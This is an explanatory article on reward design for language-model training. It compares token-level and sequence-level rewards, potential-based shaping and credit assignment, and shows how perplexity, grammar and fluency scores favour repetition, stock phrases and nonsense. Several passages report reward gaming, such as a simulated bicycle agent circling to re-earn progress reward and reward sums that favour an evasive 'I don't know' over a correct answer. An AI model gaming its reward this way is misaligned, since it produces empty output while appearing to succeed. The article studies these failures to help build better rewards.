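# Token-level, sequence-level and adaptive rewards for language generation: what grammar, fluency and n-gram scores miss

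## What is a reward for generated text, and how much of the text does it see?

A reward for generated text is a numerical score for what a language model has written. Developers use rewards to compare finished models and to train models to produce high-scoring text more often. The score can come from a grammar checker, from a count of the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written one, from a program that runs unit tests on generated code, or from a second neural network. Many of these scores take very little computation, and many are high for text that no reader would want, such as one sentence repeated over and over, or paragraphs that are grammatical but make no sense. Which failures a score misses depends largely on how much of the text it takes into account.

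### How a language model writes and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A decoding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit. The program may take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that flattens or sharpens them. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. The model is called a generator or, in reinforcement learning, a policy.

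Training usually starts with next-token prediction. The training program takes a reference text, typically one that people wrote, and adjusts the model to lower this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the tokens of the reference text, $T$ is its length, $\theta$ are the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to the real next token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The model with the lowest loss is the one that makes the reference texts as a whole most probable, so the method is also called maximum likelihood. The usual measure of the result is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

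During this training the model only ever continues correct text. Even if it predicts the wrong fifth word, it is given the right one before it predicts the sixth. At generation time it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and warned that errors would accumulate along the text. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed replacing more and more of the true preceding tokens with the model's own as training goes on. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate a flaw in this remedy with the reference sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so training teaches it to write the word twice.

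Researchers have long disagreed about how much damage exposure bias does. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed a bound from research on imitation learning. If a model makes an average error of $\epsilon$ per step on correct prefixes, its total error over $T$ steps of its own text lies between $T\epsilon$ (no accumulation) and $T^2\epsilon$ (the worst case). They had the small version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages and found that error grew at a rate close to the worst case. With greedy decoding, the model made 61% more errors than it would have without accumulation, and with plain random sampling it made 39% more. Perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the error per step (0.9997) but poorly with the accumulated error (0.40). The study used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, in place of a perfect writer, so these results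 measure drift from a related model. An earlier paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), found some loss of quality, but the gap did not widen as the prefix grew, and the models often recovered from a bad start.

Some of the error that practitioners attribute to exposure bias may instead arise because the model cannot represent the true distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. If some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, next-token training on enough data reduces the error over whole texts at a rate that need not depend on their length. If no setting does, training can settle on a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to length. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive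 Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen without any exposure bias, because one rare kind of prompt can add so much loss over a long text that training fits it at the expense of common prompts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) test drift more cleanly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They asked models to keep a running sum over many turns, then altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, and bigger models were no more resistant. Models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Keeping a sum is very different from writing prose, but the experiment isolates the effect of a model's own past errors, which earlier work had struggled to do.

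### Reinforcement learning on text

If trouble appears only when the model continues its own text, an obvious response is to grade that text. Reinforcement learning does so in a loop, which Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, lay out for newcomers: sample responses to a prompt, give each a numerical reward, adjust the weights so that well-rewarded responses become more probable, and repeat. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

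$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, $y$ is a text that the generator writes in response, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and sampled texts. Many systems also subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the generator's probabilities away from those of the starting model.

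To climb this objective, the training program needs its gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which to change the weights. The difficulty is that most rewards have no useful derivative. Nobody can differentiate a unit test, or a count of matching word sequences. The way round is an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to $J$, it gives the policy gradient, known in its basic form as REINFORCE:

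$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the sampled text, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is now the length of the sample. Each term of the sum is the change in the weights that would make one token more probable at its position. The baseline $b$ is a typical reward, often the average over recent samples, and subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose the generator writes two texts that earn 0.9 and 0.3, and the baseline is 0.6. The update then pushes the probability of every token in the first text up and of every token in the second down, both scaled by 0.3. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so any procedure that returns a number can supply it.

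If human-written texts replace the samples and the multiplier is always 1, the formula gives the same update as next-token training, a point that RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* makes about machine translation. Reinforcement learning differs in that the model learns from its own samples, and the multiplier sets how much each one counts.

Training on a reward can reinforce only what the generator already writes some of the time. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably, while another that produced it about 0.5% of the time never did. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work from random weights, so they started with a model that next-token training had already brought to a reasonable level.

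### When the reward arrives and what it depends on

Discussions of rewards tend to confuse timing, or when the reward is given, with field of view, or how much text the reward depends on. A token-level reward gives a score for each token as the generator produces it, and a sequence-level reward gives one score for the finished text. Either kind of score may depend on a few neighbouring words, the whole text, or the whole set of texts that the generator produces. A sequence-level reward often doesn't take the whole text into account, even though it is given for the finished text.

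Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to turn negative reviews into positive ones, among other changes of style. Their fluency reward for each token is the probability that a separate language model gives it after the preceding tokens. Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim (2022), in *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to shorten sentences by deleting words. Their fluency reward averages a language model's scores for each token, and the model receives it once, at the end. Despite the difference in timing, both rewards measure how well each word fits its surroundings. They are local criteria, meaning scores that depend mainly on short stretches of neighbouring words. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement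 Learning* (2017) used a similar reward, the probability of the sentence adjusted for its length.

A grammar score shows the point most sharply. Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, grade the grammaticality of a text with $n$ sentences as

$$y_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(l_i + g_i)$$

where $l_i$ measures how probable the words of sentence $i$ are in their places, and $g_i$ is a classifier's judgement of whether the sentence is acceptable English. The result is one number for the whole text, yet no term involves more than one sentence. Shuffle the sentences and $y_g$ stays exactly as it was. Replace the text with fifty copies of its best sentence and $y_g$ goes up, or at worst stays level. Zhu and Bhat do not rely on this term alone: they add others that compare sentences for repetition, check that adjacent ones are related, and test whether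 the order is natural.

Upadhyay and colleagues use the opposite combination. Their style reward goes to individual tokens, but its size comes from a classifier applied to the complete sentence. The word "dense" adds to the confusion because it usually refers to a reward for each token, whereas Clay and colleagues use it for a reward that is given once per text and includes partial credit for coming close to the target.

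"Global" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the whole text or to the whole distribution of texts. A verifier that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is global in the first sense only. It gives a per-output score, which doesn't depend on what else the generator wrote. A distribution-level criterion compares many outputs with each other or with a body of reference texts. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, built a reward of this kind. It rises as a completion gets closer to the reference and falls as it gets closer to the other completions sampled for the same prompt, so the same text scores lower among near-copies of itself. A discriminator's score also depends on the whole set, because a discriminator is a classifier trained to tell reference texts from the generator's outputs.

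### Four kinds of degenerate output

Degenerate output scores well on some measure and is nonetheless repetitive, incoherent, empty or nearly the same every time.

Repetition is the easiest to recognise. In an example from Arora and colleagues, GPT-2 was given a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War and, under greedy decoding, wrote "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" over and over. Newer models also repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, a small model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. They trace the looping partly to next-token training. Suppose the right next step has probability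 0.7 in the training data and restating a known fact has 0.3, but the model cannot distinguish the right step from four similar-looking wrong ones. It spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14, so restating the fact becomes the most probable move.

Incoherence is harder to spot at a glance when the text is fluent. When GPT-2 continued the same passage using beam search, which keeps several candidate texts as it generates, it wrote that the officer tried to join the Confederacy in the spring of 1788. Each clause is good English, but the Confederacy did not exist until some seventy years later.

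Chatbots tend to give safe, generic replies such as "I don't know", whatever the question. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to the likelihood objective. A message usually has many possible specific replies, each rare, while a few stock phrases recur throughout the training data. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) argues that maximum likelihood steers the model towards those phrases.

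Detecting collapse across samples requires more than one response to the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. They were re-examining *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reports near-identical answers to open-ended questions both within and across models. They accept the concentration on rivers but doubt the wider claim, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and without human answers to the same prompts it is unclear how much similarity is normal.

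A wide enough field of view makes it possible to detect a failure, though a given score may still ignore what lies inside it.

| Degenerate output | Neighbouring words | Whole text | Whole set of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Only loops short enough to fit in the window | Yes | Yes, by comparison with reference texts that do not loop |
| Fluent incoherence | No | Yes | Only if the comparison covers links between sentences |
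| Safe generic answers | No | Only if the score also takes in the prompt | Yes, across different prompts |
| Collapse across samples | No | No, since each text is acceptable alone | Yes |

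## Does it matter whether the reward is paid per token or per text?

A single reward for a whole text can penalize words that were fine. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a chatbot that is asked "what's your name" and replies "I don't know", where the human reply was "I am John". A discriminator gives the chatbot's reply a low score, and the policy gradient then lowers the probability of all three words with the same multiplier, although only "don't" and "know" were wrong. Credit assignment is the task of working out which parts of a text earned its score.

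A single final reward is still right on average. The word "I" also begins good replies, which push its probability back up. Over enough samples, the pushes that have nothing to do with a token cancel out, and the token is left with the expected score of the texts that continue from it. In symbols, for the token at position $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(y_{\le t})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big],\qquad Q(y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

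where $y_{\le t}$ is the text up to and including that token. The left side uses the score of one finished sample, and the right side uses the average score over all the ways the generator might finish. The two gradients are equal in expectation, but the left one is much noisier, because the score of one sample also depends on every choice that came after the token.

The noise from a single reward per text gets worse with length. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for large language models, Zhang (2026) gives a length of about 500 tokens for answers to simple mathematics problems and about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition problems. In one test of coding agents, a single attempt averaged 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt, compares each answer's reward with the group's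 average, and applies the result to every token of that answer. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and fails, dozens of correct later actions get the same penalty. Zhang found 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main purpose is to assign credit better.

### Scoring a text before it is finished

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, trained a generator against a discriminator that could score only finished texts. To judge a token in the middle, they had the generator complete the text several times from that point, sampling at random, and averaged the discriminator's scores:

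$$\hat Q(y_{\le t})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(y^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(N)}$ are $N$ completions, known as rollouts, that all begin with $y_{\le t}$, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a text is real. Suppose five rollouts from "I" score 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, averaging 0.5, while five from "I don't" score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, averaging 0.2. The drop of 0.3 identifies "don't" as the token that lowered the score.

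Rollouts take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used five for each prefix, so a 20-token reply required 100 extra samples. A batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor, and they had to spread the work over eight. The number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more prefixes and each one takes more tokens to complete. At five rollouts per token, a 23,000-token answer would need 115,000 rollouts. Yu and colleagues point out that a simpler model can generate the rollouts when speed matters, but its completions may differ from what the generator would write.

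Training the discriminator to score unfinished texts takes less computation than rollouts. Li and colleagues tried both methods, calling each "reward for every generation step", or REGS. For the first, they trained the discriminator to tell prefixes of human replies from prefixes of machine replies. The first word of a reply appears in all its prefixes, so a discriminator trained on all of them would overfit to the opening words. They therefore drew only one prefix at random from each reply. Training was much faster than with rollouts, but the discriminator was less accurate, and rollouts gave better results when time was less of a constraint.

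de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, used a recurrent discriminator, a network that reads a text one token at a time and can output a score after each. A single pass over the text yields a reward for every position:

$$r_t = 2D(y_t\mid y_{<t})-1$$

The reward is 1 for a prefix that the discriminator rates as certainly real, −1 for one it rates as certainly fake, and 0 for a score of 0.5. ScratchGAN started from random weights, without the next-token training that earlier text GANs relied on. At that stage every finished sentence is an obvious fake and the discriminator scores it close to zero, so a reward given only at the end leaves the generator almost nothing to learn from. A reward for each prefix can still favour a plausible opening word.

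This method avoids rollouts, but a discriminator that judges every prefix may be harder to train than one that judges whole sentences. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also had to give the discriminator each token's position, because otherwise the generated sentences did not match real ones in length. They still needed very large batches to reduce the noise in the gradient, and batch size made the biggest difference of the features they added one by one.

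Prefix scores and rollout averages also measure different things. Many human replies begin with "I don't", so a prefix discriminator may rate it as quite natural. A rollout average depends on how the current generator tends to continue, so it is low if the generator nearly always writes "know" next.

### Payments that add up to the final score

Extra rewards along the way can change what counts as the best behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a program being trained to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because each lap earned the reward for progress again.

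The slides present a result from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that explains both the fault and the cure. Assign to every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then add to the ordinary reward, for each move from $s$ to $s'$, the amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Whatever the potential, every policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no new ones appear. Riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding towards it earned, so a full circle pays nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary: apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

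For a language model the state is the text so far, and training on text often uses no discounting, so $\gamma=1$. Let the potential start at 0 before the first token and end at the final score $r$. If each token earns the change it causes, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}\big)=\Phi_T-\Phi_0=r$$

Suppose a four-token text has a potential that starts at zero and is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 after each token. Each token's reward is the change in potential, so the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to the final score of 1.0. Token rewards add up to the final score for every text the generator could write, so the ranking of texts and the best policy stay the same. The standard version of shaping keeps the final reward and adds the change in potential at each token, with the potential set to zero once the text ends. It gives the same token rewards,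 since the last token gets $1.0+(0-0.4)=0.6$.

Per-token rewards can help even when the total stays the same, because the update for a token needs to count only the rewards from that token onwards. Earlier rewards cannot depend on it. In the example, the remaining rewards add up to 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which is the final score minus the potential just before each token. The potential therefore acts as a baseline that changes along the text, and a good baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

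The third token lowered the potential by 0.1, but the rewards from that token onward total 0.5 because the last token more than made up for the drop. A training program could use the −0.1 alone and ignore the later rewards. That signal is far less noisy, but it is correct only if the potential was an accurate forecast. When $\Phi$ equals the expected final score given the text so far, each token's reward is exactly its advantage, meaning how much better it was than the generator's average choice at that point. Rollouts estimate the same quantity but require generating many completions.

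The guarantee has conditions that practical systems often break. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), shaping added to a final reward must use the same discount as the overall return, and the potential must be zero at the end. If a program rewarded the plain differences above but discounted later rewards by 0.9 per token, the example would total about 0.83. Another text with the same final score but all its progress in the first token would total 1.0, so the program would reward a text more just for making progress earlier.

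Some designers deliberately break the condition. *SHAPE* (2026) applies a heavier discount to longer segments of reasoning to discourage padding. This changes the original objective in theory, but the paper's analysis shows that correct solutions still receive more reward than incorrect ones. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the potential must stay fixed while the generator trains. A discriminator that keeps learning breaks that requirement, though its final score keeps changing whether the reward is given per token or per text.

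### Token rewards that add up to something else

A common token reward is the probability that a fixed language model gives to each word. Suppose a designer adds it to a final score, which is 1 if the reply answers the question and 0 if it doesn't. The results below for the two replies from the opening example use invented but plausible probabilities.

| Reply | Token rewards | Sum | Final score | Total |
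|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am John" | 0.3, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| "I don't know" | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

The answer has the higher final score, but the evasion has the higher total. The most informative word, the name, gets the smallest reward because it is hard to predict. If the designer treated the running sum as a potential and set it to zero at the end, the last token's reward would cancel that sum (0.41 for the answer, 1.50 for the evasion), and the answer would score higher, 1 to 0.

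The same reward also favours longer texts, because a probability is never negative and so another word never lowers the total. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, where they trained a model to assign token rewards that would reproduce a ranking of whole texts. With a simple sum of positive rewards, longer texts tended to rank higher whatever their quality, so they tried averages and softened versions of the maximum and minimum instead. Using the logarithm of the probability favours shorter texts, because every term is zero or negative and stopping early avoids further losses.

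ScratchGAN's rewards do not add up to the final score either. The generator receives a reward for each convincing prefix, so a sentence that goes wrong on its last word keeps most of the reward from its earlier words. This objective differs from fooling a discriminator once, at the end. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose, since it is also reasonable to want text whose every prefix looks real.

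Rewards for partial progress can go wrong in the same way. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) list the intermediate results in a reference solution to a mathematics problem and reward the model as it reaches them. Under a naive version of this scheme, an answer that reaches many of those results and then fails can score higher than one that solves the problem by another route. To prevent this, they credit every intermediate result automatically once the model reaches the goal. They prove that the best policies then match those under a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy can reach the goal with certainty. If the length limit is too tight for a complete solution, the best policy is to collect partial credit.

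### Token rewards for large language models

Interest in finer rewards has returned with large models, and some reported gains are sizeable. In a January 2025 update, Yang and colleagues compared token-level rewards with a single reward per response on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The token-level version scored 49.3 against 36.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but only 7.93 against 7.76 on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. Yang and colleagues also consider single tokens too fine a unit and propose rewarding segments that are complete in meaning.

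*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) derives token rewards from written criticism. OpenAI's GPT-4o first reasons about a response, then writes a critique and quotes the phrases it praises or faults. A smaller model learns to produce the same kind of feedback and supplies the rewards during training. Tokens in praised phrases earn 1, tokens in faulted phrases earn −1, and all others earn 0. These values replace the single multiplier in the policy gradient. In practice, the implementation also adds a KL penalty and uses a learned forecast of future reward to reduce noise.

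Text2Grad scored 0.291 on summaries of Reddit posts using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 0.262 with one reward per summary. Text2Grad also converged 22% faster. On four sets of programming problems, Text2Grad solved 66.1% on average, compared with 62.5% for PPO.

Rewarding more tokens did not improve training. When Wang and colleagues labelled about 70% of the tokens in the summaries, instead of the roughly 30% in selected phrases, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, almost the same as the 0.195 from supervised training alone. They attribute this to labels on function words and other tokens that had little to do with quality. On the programming problems, the average fell to 59.2%, below PPO, when GPT-4o labelled the phrases without reasoning first. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026)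 also warns that token-level rewards in long conversations often have high variance and lead to overfitting.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reward timing. Text2Grad's reward model learns from critiques that explain what is wrong, whereas the PPO baseline receives a single number, so the two methods differ in what the reward contains as well as when it arrives. Text2Grad also needs thousands of GPT-4o annotations and a reward model that writes a critique for every sample.

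Fu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they use the same measure to reward both whole responses and parts of them. They trained a small model on synthetic mathematics problems that needed chains of 8, 16 or 24 steps. The first reward depended only on the final answer. The second was based on how many of the reference solution's intermediate results the response reached, and the model received it once, at the end. The third used the same measure but split each response into four chunks and rewarded each chunk for the progress it added. All three versions had the same budget of 400 million training tokens, and the table gives the share of problems that each solved.

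| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, paid at the end | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Intermediate results, paid at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Intermediate results, paid per chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The first two rows differ in what the reward counts, and the last two differ only in when the reward comes. At 16 steps, counting intermediate results raised success from 8.4% to 33.4%, and rewarding them earlier added another 8 points. At 24 steps, counting them helped only when the reward came per chunk, which doubled the success rate. On the easiest problems, earlier rewards did worse.

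Their theory gives a reason why timing matters more on long problems. Suppose a problem has $n$ steps, and the model completes each with probability $p$ once it has completed the steps that this one depends on. The signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient (the size of the useful signal relative to random variation) then scales as follows:

- With a reward for the final answer only, it shrinks like $p^{n/2}$. For $p=0.5$ and $n=20$, that is about 0.001.
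- With partial credit paid at the end, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.22 for the same 20 steps.
- With partial credit paid as each step succeeds, it shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, and if the steps are independent it grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

These are growth rates up to constant factors, and the last two hold under further regularity conditions. They show why delaying the reward can determine whether a model learns anything within a realistic budget, even when early and late rewards have the same optimum.

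Whether the reward comes per token or per text mainly affects the speed and noise of learning, as long as the token rewards add up to the same score. The failures a reward can catch depend on what it takes into account. Giving Zhu and Bhat's grammar term word by word, as changes in a potential, would speed up training, but fifty copies of a text's best sentence would still score at least as high as the text itself.

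## Why do grammar and fluency scores approve of bad text?

Grammar and fluency scores measure how closely a text resembles ordinary written language. They catch garbled sentences well. But repeating a sentence can raise the score, because each repeat is still grammatical and much easier to predict. Stock phrases also score well because they are easier to predict than informative ones.

### How the scores work

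The most common fluency score is the perplexity of the finished text under a language model, or simply the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\bar\ell(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}),\qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y)=e^{-\bar\ell(y)}$$

$y$ is a text of $T$ tokens and $p$ is the scoring model, usually a different model from the generator. A text with lower perplexity counts as more fluent. The calculation needs no human-written reference and often leaves out the prompt. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) recommends perplexity for spotting garbled text, but only as a supporting measure, because a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

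A masked language model such as RoBERTa learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. To compute its version of perplexity, we hide one token at a time and replace $p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ in the formula with the probability of the hidden token given all the others.

Acceptability classifiers learn from CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which contains about 10,000 English sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. The score is the probability that the classifier gives to the "acceptable" label. Grammar checkers instead apply rules for agreement, spelling and punctuation, and can show exactly where an error is. Their score is usually the number of errors per word or per sentence.

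All these scores are good at detecting the errors they were built to detect. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged Wikipedia paragraphs by dropping articles and prepositions, putting verbs in their base form, swapping neighbouring words and doubling single words. Perplexity, where lower is better, rose under both GPT-2 and RoBERTa as they added more errors. Perplexity also detects severe failures. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) used GPT-2 to score scientific abstracts that various models had simplified. Llama-3-8B's versions had a perplexity of 16, while those from Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, exceeded 600.

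### Why repetition is so probable

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages from web pages and used the same model to measure the perplexity of the continuations. They also counted how many continuations ended in a loop, with a phrase repeated at least three times in a row. The paper introduced nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%.

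| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding produces text with far lower perplexity than human writing, but the text is not better. Holtzman and colleagues traced the low perplexity to a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. This happened with almost every phrase they tried, including random ones.

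Newer models also assign high probability to repeated text. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated ordinary sentences up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After one copy, the typical token of the next copy already had a probability above 0.95. After 200 copies, the chance of a model leaving the loop at a typical token ranged from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 65 million across the models.

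Repetition can lower a text's perplexity without adding information. Suppose a sentence has a loss of 3 per token the first time it appears, which is a perplexity of about 20, and each repeat has a loss of only 0.1. If the sentence appears ten times, the average loss is $(3+9\times0.1)/10=0.39$, a perplexity of about 1.5.

A text that has already repeated a sentence five times probably will repeat it again, so the scoring model is right to predict that. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) makes this point about a single token repeated 20 times, which people would also expect to continue. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models repeat themselves more when their training data contain more repetition. Very little repetition in the data may be enough to cause this. In a synthetic task, Pipis and colleagues made one training example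 in a thousand an endless loop. The trained model behaved normally at first, but once it had repeated the loop a few times, the probability of repeating it again rose towards 1.

Summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them removes the advantage of extra copies but brings back the bias towards short texts. When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search with 64 or more candidates, the larger GPT-2 models tended to stop immediately after the prompt.

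### Why stock phrases score well

Suppose each token of a stock reply such as "I don't know" has a probability of 0.5, and each token of an informative reply has a probability of 0.1. The stock reply has an average log-probability of $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ per token (a perplexity of 2), and the informative one has $\ln 0.1=-2.30$ (a perplexity of 10). If the scoring model isn't given the question, these scores are the same for every question. Including the question raises the score of a correct answer, but "I don't know" is still a plausible reply to nearly anything.

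Holtzman and colleagues argue that human text is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. Human writing regularly includes words that are hard to predict, and those words carry most of the information. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4's rewrites of people's personal narratives lowered their average GPT-2 perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7, while Claude Sonnet's lowered it to 20.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 21.8. A fluency score based on perplexity would rate all three as improvements, though the drop shows only that the wording became more typical.

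Holtzman and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for the perplexity of human text rather than the lowest possible value. This is a better target, but bad text can still easily hit it by accident, because perplexity depends only on the average loss per token. If half the tokens of a text are a repeating loop with a loss of 0.05 each and the other half are gibberish with a loss of 5 each, the perplexity is about 12.5, almost exactly the human figure in the table.

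### Stress tests with nonsense

He et al. ran their stress tests in 2022, when GPT-2 was a standard scoring model. They took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each, damaged them or replaced them with nonsense, and checked whether the score got worse. A score failed if the bad texts did at least as well as the real ones.

One test used text made by stringing together random picks from the most frequent four-word sequences in Wikipedia. The results read like "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". The table gives negated perplexities, so values closer to zero are better.

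| Text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Real paragraphs | −25.6 | −3.0 |
| Random strings of the 10 most frequent sequences | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| The same with the 50 most frequent | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| The same with the 100 most frequent | −18.2 | −4.0 |

GPT-2 scored all three kinds of nonsense above the real paragraphs, and RoBERTa did so for the first two. The token-by-token probabilities show that the first word of each sequence often has a low probability, but later words are easier to predict. After "in the middle", for example, "of" is nearly certain. Because most tokens are easy to predict from the two or three before them, the average score stays high despite the jumps between sequences.

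In another test, they added copies of a paragraph's last four words to its end. With 30 copies, the GPT-2 score (negative perplexity) improved from −21.8 to −8.1. GPT-2 must have predicted the added tokens almost perfectly, since 256 tokens with a perplexity of 21.8 followed by 120 perfectly predicted ones would have a combined perplexity of about 8.2. GPT-2 perplexity had correctly penalized single doubled words such as "to to", which are hard to predict, but once a phrase has repeated many times, each further copy is easy to predict.

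Part of the explanation is the models' attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in the text influences the processing of another. He et al. averaged GPT-2's attention across the whole network and found that, apart from the first token, most of it went to recent tokens. In RoBERTa, a lot of attention went to particular tokens regardless of their position. The analysis used only two sample paragraphs, and attention patterns are indirect evidence of what a model has used.

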